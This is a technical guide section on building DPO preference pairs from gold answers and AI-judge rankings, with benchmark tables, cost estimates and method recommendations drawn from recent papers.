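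### Ties

Pairing the top-ranked answer with the bottom-ranked one always produces a preference pair, even when all the answers are equally good. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model had to name the topic of a passage about early colour film. Two of the samples, "Color cinematography" and "Color motion-picture photography", were both correct, but a reward model scored them 7.469 and 7.719.

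If these were the lowest and highest scores for the prompt, the usual rule would label the first answer rejected and the second chosen. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a score difference of 0.25 means only a 56% chance that the second answer is better, but the dataset would record the pair like any other. A model trained on this pair could learn only a preference for one wording.

Wang and colleagues address this by adding a part to the reward model that predicts the average score for each prompt, called the value. In the example, the value is 5.375. Both answers score above it, so both count as good and the method doesn't compare them. A prompt is useful only if it has answers on both sides of the value. Early in training, the method also ignores answers within 1.1 points of the value, then gradually lowers this margin to zero.

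The researchers used the method to improve a reward model during reinforcement learning, not to build pairs for DPO. The reward model's accuracy, averaged over six benchmarks, started at 76.0%. Depending on which model supplied the answers, further training on best-against-worst pairs left it at 76.0% or 76.1%, while the new method raised it to 76.7% or 77.3%.

Using the samples' actual average instead of a predicted value lowered accuracy to about 69%. One likely reason is that some answers in a group always fall below its average. For the two film answers alone, the average would be 7.594, which would separate them again.

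For DPO data, the simplest protection is a minimum score gap, and even a half-point minimum would remove this pair. It wouldn't remove a pair of correct answers that the scorer rates far apart, perhaps because one is longer. Requiring the rejected answer to fall below a fixed standard would remove more of those pairs, but it would also remove comparisons between good answers and better ones, such as D over C in the jacket example.

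## Using gold answers and judge rankings together

A developer who has gold answers and can also run an AI judge could build preference pairs from either. Chen and colleagues compared the two approaches when they tested SPIN against DPO on judged pairs.

### SPIN against DPO on judged pairs

The DPO and SPIN models started from the same SFT checkpoint. The DPO model trained on about 62,000 UltraFeedback pairs labelled by GPT-4. The SPIN model trained on 50,000 UltraChat prompts, with the gold answer always used as the preferred response.

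| | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MMLU | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 43.73 | 26.76 | 60.92 | 58.14 |
| DPO on judged pairs | 55.19 | 33.43 | 58.52 | 61.31 |
| SPIN, round 1 | 49.18 | 35.10 | 60.03 | 60.80 |
| SPIN, round 2 | 55.17 | 35.78 | 59.34 | 62.12 |
| SPIN, round 4 | 54.90 | 38.97 | 59.99 | 63.16 |
| SPIN, round 4, then DPO on judged pairs | 60.07 | 37.98 | 59.68 | 64.05 |

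After one round, SPIN was half a point behind DPO, mainly because its TruthfulQA score was six points lower. After two rounds it was 0.8 points ahead.

The two runs differed in more than their labels. Their prompts came from different datasets, and the starting model had already seen SPIN's prompts during SFT. By the time SPIN overtook DPO, it had trained for two epochs on 50,000 pairs and two more on 100,000. OpenAI models wrote the UltraChat gold answers, and an OpenAI model judged the UltraFeedback pairs, so the comparison doesn't show how useful human demonstrations are.

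The benchmarks are a further limitation because the model chooses among given answers in five of the six and writes its own only in GSM8K. A dataset that mainly improved the model's writing would raise this average only a little. MT-Bench would be a better test, but Chen and colleagues' table of MT-Bench scores does not include the DPO model.

The last row shows that judged pairs still helped after four rounds of SPIN. The reported average is 64.05, but the six scores behind it average 64.74, so one of the figures is probably a misprint. The model improved either way. It may have learned something from the judged pairs that it hadn't learned from the gold answers, or it may have benefited only from seeing 62,000 new prompts.

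### Tests on shared prompts

A fairer test would use the same prompts for both methods. *More is Less* did this for safety training. Training on pairs with GPT-4o's answer as the preferred one and the model's own as the rejected one led to far more failures than training on pairs of the model's own best and worst answers.

For general prompts, *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of using the same gold answers. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the gold answers to 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts for about $40 in total. The researchers fine-tuned two models on these answers, then sampled five completions per prompt at temperature 0.8. They ranked the completions in different ways and, for each ranking, trained with DPO on the best and worst. In the two rows with a judge, the fine-tuned model judged its own completions.

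| Ranking used for DPO | Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval | Llama 3 8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5 7B, AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5 7B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT on gold answers only) | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Word overlap with the gold answer | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| Embedding similarity to the gold answer | 58.8 | 53.0 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| Judge without the gold answer | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
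| Judge with the gold answer | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| Separate reward model | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

Showing the judge the gold answer improved all four scores, although the 2.3-point gain for Qwen on Arena-Hard is within the margin of error. The models also matched or slightly outscored those trained with a separate reward model. The table has no row for pairs that prefer the gold answer to a sample, so it can't be used to compare the quality of SPIN's labels with a judge's. The results show that gold answers are still useful after SFT for ranking the model's own completions.

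### Four combinations

A developer can combine the two sources of labels in four ways.

The developer can add the gold answer to the K completions as another candidate, shuffle them, and remove anything that identifies the gold answer. The judge ranks all the candidates, and the best and worst form a preference pair, regardless of their source.

The judge sees the gold answer beside the completions and uses it as a reference to assess them. The gold answer itself never appears in a preference pair.

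A developer can pair the gold answer with a sampled completion, as in SPIN, and then use a judge to filter the pairs. The judge compares the two answers in both orders, and the pair stays in the dataset only if the judge prefers the gold answer both times.

**The closest completion.** The developer ranks the completions by their similarity to the gold answer, then pairs the most similar with the least similar.

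The next table shows the pairs each of these methods produces for the jacket problem, assuming the judge makes no mistakes. The last column shows the pairs for a harder prompt on which all four completions are wrong.

| Method | Jacket problem | All four completions wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gold over every sample, no judge | Gold over A, B, C and D | Gold over all four |
| Judge alone | D over A | Least bad over worst |
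| Gold answer as a candidate | D over A | Gold over worst |
| Gold answer as a reference | D over A or C over A | Least bad over worst |
| Judge's veto | Gold over A and B | Gold over all four |
| Closest completion | C over A | Most similar over least similar |

Adding the gold answer as a candidate changes nothing on the jacket problem, because D ranks above it. On the harder prompt, the gold answer is the only correct candidate. The other methods that choose among the model's own completions would train the model to prefer one wrong answer to another, unless the developer also sets a minimum score for the chosen answer.

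Xu and colleagues used the candidate method for translation, with automatic quality models as the judge. A developer should count how often the gold answer wins. If it is chosen in 70% of pairs and rejected in 2%, a classifier that recognises only the gold writer's style, and guesses when the gold answer is absent, will pick the chosen answer 84% of the time, so the problem of writer cues returns.

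Ties are more common when there are more candidates. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* describes picking the chosen answer at random when several tie for the top score, and keeping up to two rejected answers when several tie for the lowest.

The closest-completion method picks C over A by word overlap. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, this method raised AlpacaEval scores by 2 to 7 points over SFT, while a judge that saw the gold answer raised them by 19 to 21. The closest-completion method did much better on Arena-Hard, which consists mostly of technical problems. For Llama, its score there was within two points of the score for a judge that did not see the gold answer.

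### Instructions for a judge with a gold answer

Shi and colleagues also measured how often judges agreed with people about which of two answers was better. They tested 11 open models on five datasets, with gold answers written by GPT-4o, and averaged the results over both orders of the two answers.

| What the judge received | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Standard instructions, no gold answer | 72.3% |
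| More detailed instructions, no gold answer | 73.7% |
| An answer that the judge had written itself | 73.3% |
| GPT-4o's answer, with little guidance on how to use it | 74.0% |
| GPT-4o's answer, with instructions to pick the more similar completion | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o's answer, with detailed instructions on how to use it | 79.1% |

Giving the judge the gold answer with little guidance hardly helped. The detailed instructions were to check each completion's facts and numbers against the gold answer, and to compare how closely the completions matched it in quality.

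Weak judges gained the most. Agreement rose from 61.2% to 69.6% for Mistral 7B, but only from 85.6% to 85.9% for Llama 3.1 70B, and it fell by a point for Qwen 2.5 14B. The researchers chose judges less capable than GPT-4o, so the gold answers often contained knowledge that the judges lacked. A developer whose judge is as strong as the gold writer will probably gain less. Human-written gold answers may still help, since Shi and colleagues report that human-edited ones improved frontier judges on deliberately misleading examples.

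In the jacket problem, the gold answer protects against a judge that makes A's mistake and calculates €48. But the detailed instructions also discourage content that goes beyond the gold answer. D adds a check and a warning about a common mistake, so a judge that follows these instructions may rank C above it. The pair is then C over A, and the model gets no reward for checking its result. A developer who wants to keep D first could tell the judge to use the gold answer only to check correctness, although Shi and colleagues didn't test that wording.

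The quality of the gold answers also affects the result. With answers from GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, Llama scored 42.6 on AlpacaEval after training with a judge that didn't see them and 44.4 with one that did. On Arena-Hard, showing the judge the answers raised the score by 16.6 points, over three times the gain with DeepSeek-V3's better answers. That large gain may mostly reflect a poor baseline, because the run whose judge didn't see the answers barely improved on SFT on that benchmark.

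### False positives and false negatives in SWE-Cycle

A judge with a gold answer might reject good answers that take a different approach. Guan, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SWE-Cycle* on software, where one bug can have many valid fixes. In their benchmark, AI agents repair reported bugs and write tests for them. A judge based on Claude Opus 4.5 reads each submission, runs the code and scores it. The researchers ran this judge with and without the official solution and compared its verdicts with those of a fixed test script.

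A false positive is a submission that the judge passed but the script failed, and a false negative is the reverse.

| | False positives, with solution | False positives, without | False negatives, with solution | False negatives, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing the code | 8.7% | 14.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Writing tests | 35.2% | 34.9% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

For code fixes, seeing the solution cut false positives by more than a third but barely changed false negatives. For written tests, it made no difference to either.

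The script is a poor standard, however. When people reviewed 371 cases in which the script and the judge disagreed, they sided with the judge in 98.6% of them, so many of the false positives in the table must be correct submissions that the script rejected. The false negative rates leave out cases in which the script and the judge both reject a valid alternative fix, which is exactly the mistake that a gold answer might cause. Such cases seem to be rare, because people confirmed 85 of 86 verdicts on which the script and the judge agreed.

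The change in scores matters more for preference data. Without the official solution, the judge overrated partly correct submissions the most. Those that had scored between 0.5 and 0.75 out of 1 gained 0.14 on average, while nearly perfect ones lost 0.02. A judge without the gold answer would therefore leave a smaller gap between a partial fix and a full one, and requiring a minimum score gap would remove more of the useful pairs. Almost all of the increase came from the part of the score based on reading the code, while the part based on running it barely changed. A gold answer therefore adds little where tests can already show whether the code is correct.

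### Vetoing pairs

The safest way to use an unreliable judge is to let it only veto pairs. If it ranks completions wrongly, it can create a backwards pair. A wrong veto decision can only remove a good pair or leave in a bad one that was already in the dataset. In the jacket problem, a judge that calculates the answer as €48 would veto the pair with gold preferred over A, which is the most useful pair, but it couldn't add one with A preferred over gold.

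One recent project suggests that labels assigned without reading the answers need this kind of check. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), a paper on a Cantonese model, sampled answers from the project's own SFT models under two system prompts, one plain and one with an addition that made the answers more verbose. It labelled the verbose answers positive and the plain ones negative based on the prompt used, but Gemini 3.5 Flash's scores favoured the plain answers. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the plain answer won on 54.2% of prompts, the verbose one won on 19.9%, and 25.9% were ties.

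A veto would have kept only about a fifth of those pairs. The developers instead built their final dataset from the judge's scores, which gave 12,204 pairs for the smaller model and 14,679 for the larger one from 60,850 prompts. The evidence that the original labels were wrong comes from a single judge, which may itself be biased toward short answers. The pairs contained no gold answers, so these figures are weak evidence of how many gold-versus-sample pairs a veto would remove.

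A veto also leaves the gold answer as the chosen text in every pair, so it does nothing about cues to the writer.

### Triple Preference Optimization

An older method puts the gold answer and the ranked pair into one loss. Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Triple Preference Optimization*, trained on three answers per prompt with

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}\right) - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{gold}} \mid x)$$

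For the jacket problem, the first term could raise the probability of D relative to A, while the second raises the probability of the gold answer. If the gold answer is also the chosen answer, the formula becomes the CPO loss. TPO starts from a pretrained model and needs neither a separate SFT stage nor a reference model.

The gold answer for each prompt in these experiments was the highest-scoring of several model answers, as scored by GPT-4 or a reward model, rather than a demonstration. With 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, TPO scored 52.2 on GSM8K and 6.7 on Arena-Hard, while SFT on the gold answers followed by DPO scored 36.7 and 6.1.

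Much of the GSM8K lead may come from a weak SFT stage in the comparison. SFT scores were erratic, at 27.7 after training on 10,000 gold answers, 20.3 after 20,000 and 39.2 after 40,000. DPO on the same 10,000 pairs reached 49.8 when it started from the model trained on 20,000 gold answers.

A test with reversed labels is more relevant to a developer with an unreliable judge. Saeidi and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected answers in every pair but left the gold answers unchanged. DPO's scores fell to zero on both GSM8K and Arena-Hard, while TPO got worse but remained usable. DPO had started from a model trained on the correct gold answers, so an SFT stage before preference training protected much less than an SFT term during it.

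The method also doesn't need the gold answer to be better than the chosen one. In a set of 10,000 prompts where the two had equal scores, GSM8K fell by 0.7 points and Arena-Hard rose by 1.5.

### A budget for 10,000 prompts

The table gives the estimated cost of each method for 10,000 prompts that already have gold answers, using the same token counts and prices as the earlier cost table. The judge scores completions one at a time, except in the veto, where it compares two answers in both orders. The costs include only the judge's input tokens. The audit figure is based on three minutes per pair.

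| Method | Completions | Judge calls | gpt-oss-120b | Claude Opus 4.6 | Human audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold over one sample, no judge | 10,000 | 0 | $0 | $0 | 200 pairs, 10 hours |
| Gold over one sample, with veto | 10,000 | 20,000 | $3.90 | $130 | 300 pairs, 15 hours |
| Closest completion by word overlap | 40,000 | 0 | $0 | $0 | 200 pairs, 10 hours |
| Judge alone | 40,000 | 40,000 | $5.40 | $180 | 200 pairs, 10 hours |
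| Gold answer as a candidate | 40,000 | 50,000 | $6.75 | $225 | 200 pairs, 10 hours |
| Gold answer as a reference | 40,000 | 40,000 | $7.80 | $260 | 200 pairs, 10 hours |

With the veto, the developer should audit more pairs, checking 200 that the judge kept and about 100 that it removed. At the speed of the SPIN experiment, sampling 40,000 completions from a 7-billion-parameter model would take about 70 minutes on eight A100 processors.

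If evaluators earn $40 an hour, even the smaller audit costs $400, which is more than the judge costs in any row. Leaving out the judge therefore saves little. Comparing completions in pairs is more expensive. Shi and colleagues made ten comparisons among five completions for each prompt. Doing this for 10,000 prompts would cost about $26 with gpt-oss-120b or $850 with Claude Opus 4.6. They avoided such fees by using the model in training as the judge.

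The number of usable pairs can affect these figures more than the choice of method does. At the rate of *CantoneseLLM v2*'s smaller model, 10,000 prompts would give about 2,000 pairs. A developer who needs 10,000 pairs would therefore need about 50,000 prompts and would pay five times as much for sampling and judging.

### The choice by task

For checkable answers, the developer should use a rule to check the model's own completions against the gold answer, then rank those that pass with a judge that sees the gold answer. Shi and colleagues found that showing the judge a gold answer substantially improved results on coding and mathematics for both models, and in *SWE-Cycle* doing so reduced false positives on code fixes. When every completion is wrong, the gold answer can be the chosen one, but such pairs may not help much. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, pairs of this kind raised factual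 accuracy by less than a point on average.

**Open-ended writing** has no single right answer, so it is better to treat the gold answer as one candidate among several than as the standard for judging the others. Shi and colleagues found that gold answers helped Qwen less on creative tasks than on coding and mathematics, though they still helped Llama considerably on creative tasks. The case for treating the gold answer as a candidate is therefore modest, and the closest test of this method was on translation.

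For **refusals**, the model should write both answers, and a judge should pick the chosen one. Such pairs gave the lowest failure rates in *More is Less*. Bilibili's team found that human-written refusals made its model refuse too often. The rejected answer should comply with the unsafe request, because Razin and colleagues found that training on pairs in which both answers were refusals could make a model refuse less.

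With a **small expert dataset**, the best method depends on the number of demonstrations. If there are fewer than ten, almost any sample is worse than the expert's answer, and DITTO's large gains over SFT support pairing the two directly. With a few thousand, SFT on the gold answers should come first. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, SFT alone beat DPO with a reward model on three of four scores, although those experiments used 60,000 gold answers. The developer can then give a judge the same answers as references. Having experts mark every sample is harder to justify, because the pairs that Sencar and colleagues' specialists produced gave no statistically significant gain over their demonstrations. A few hours of expert time would be more useful for auditing the judge.
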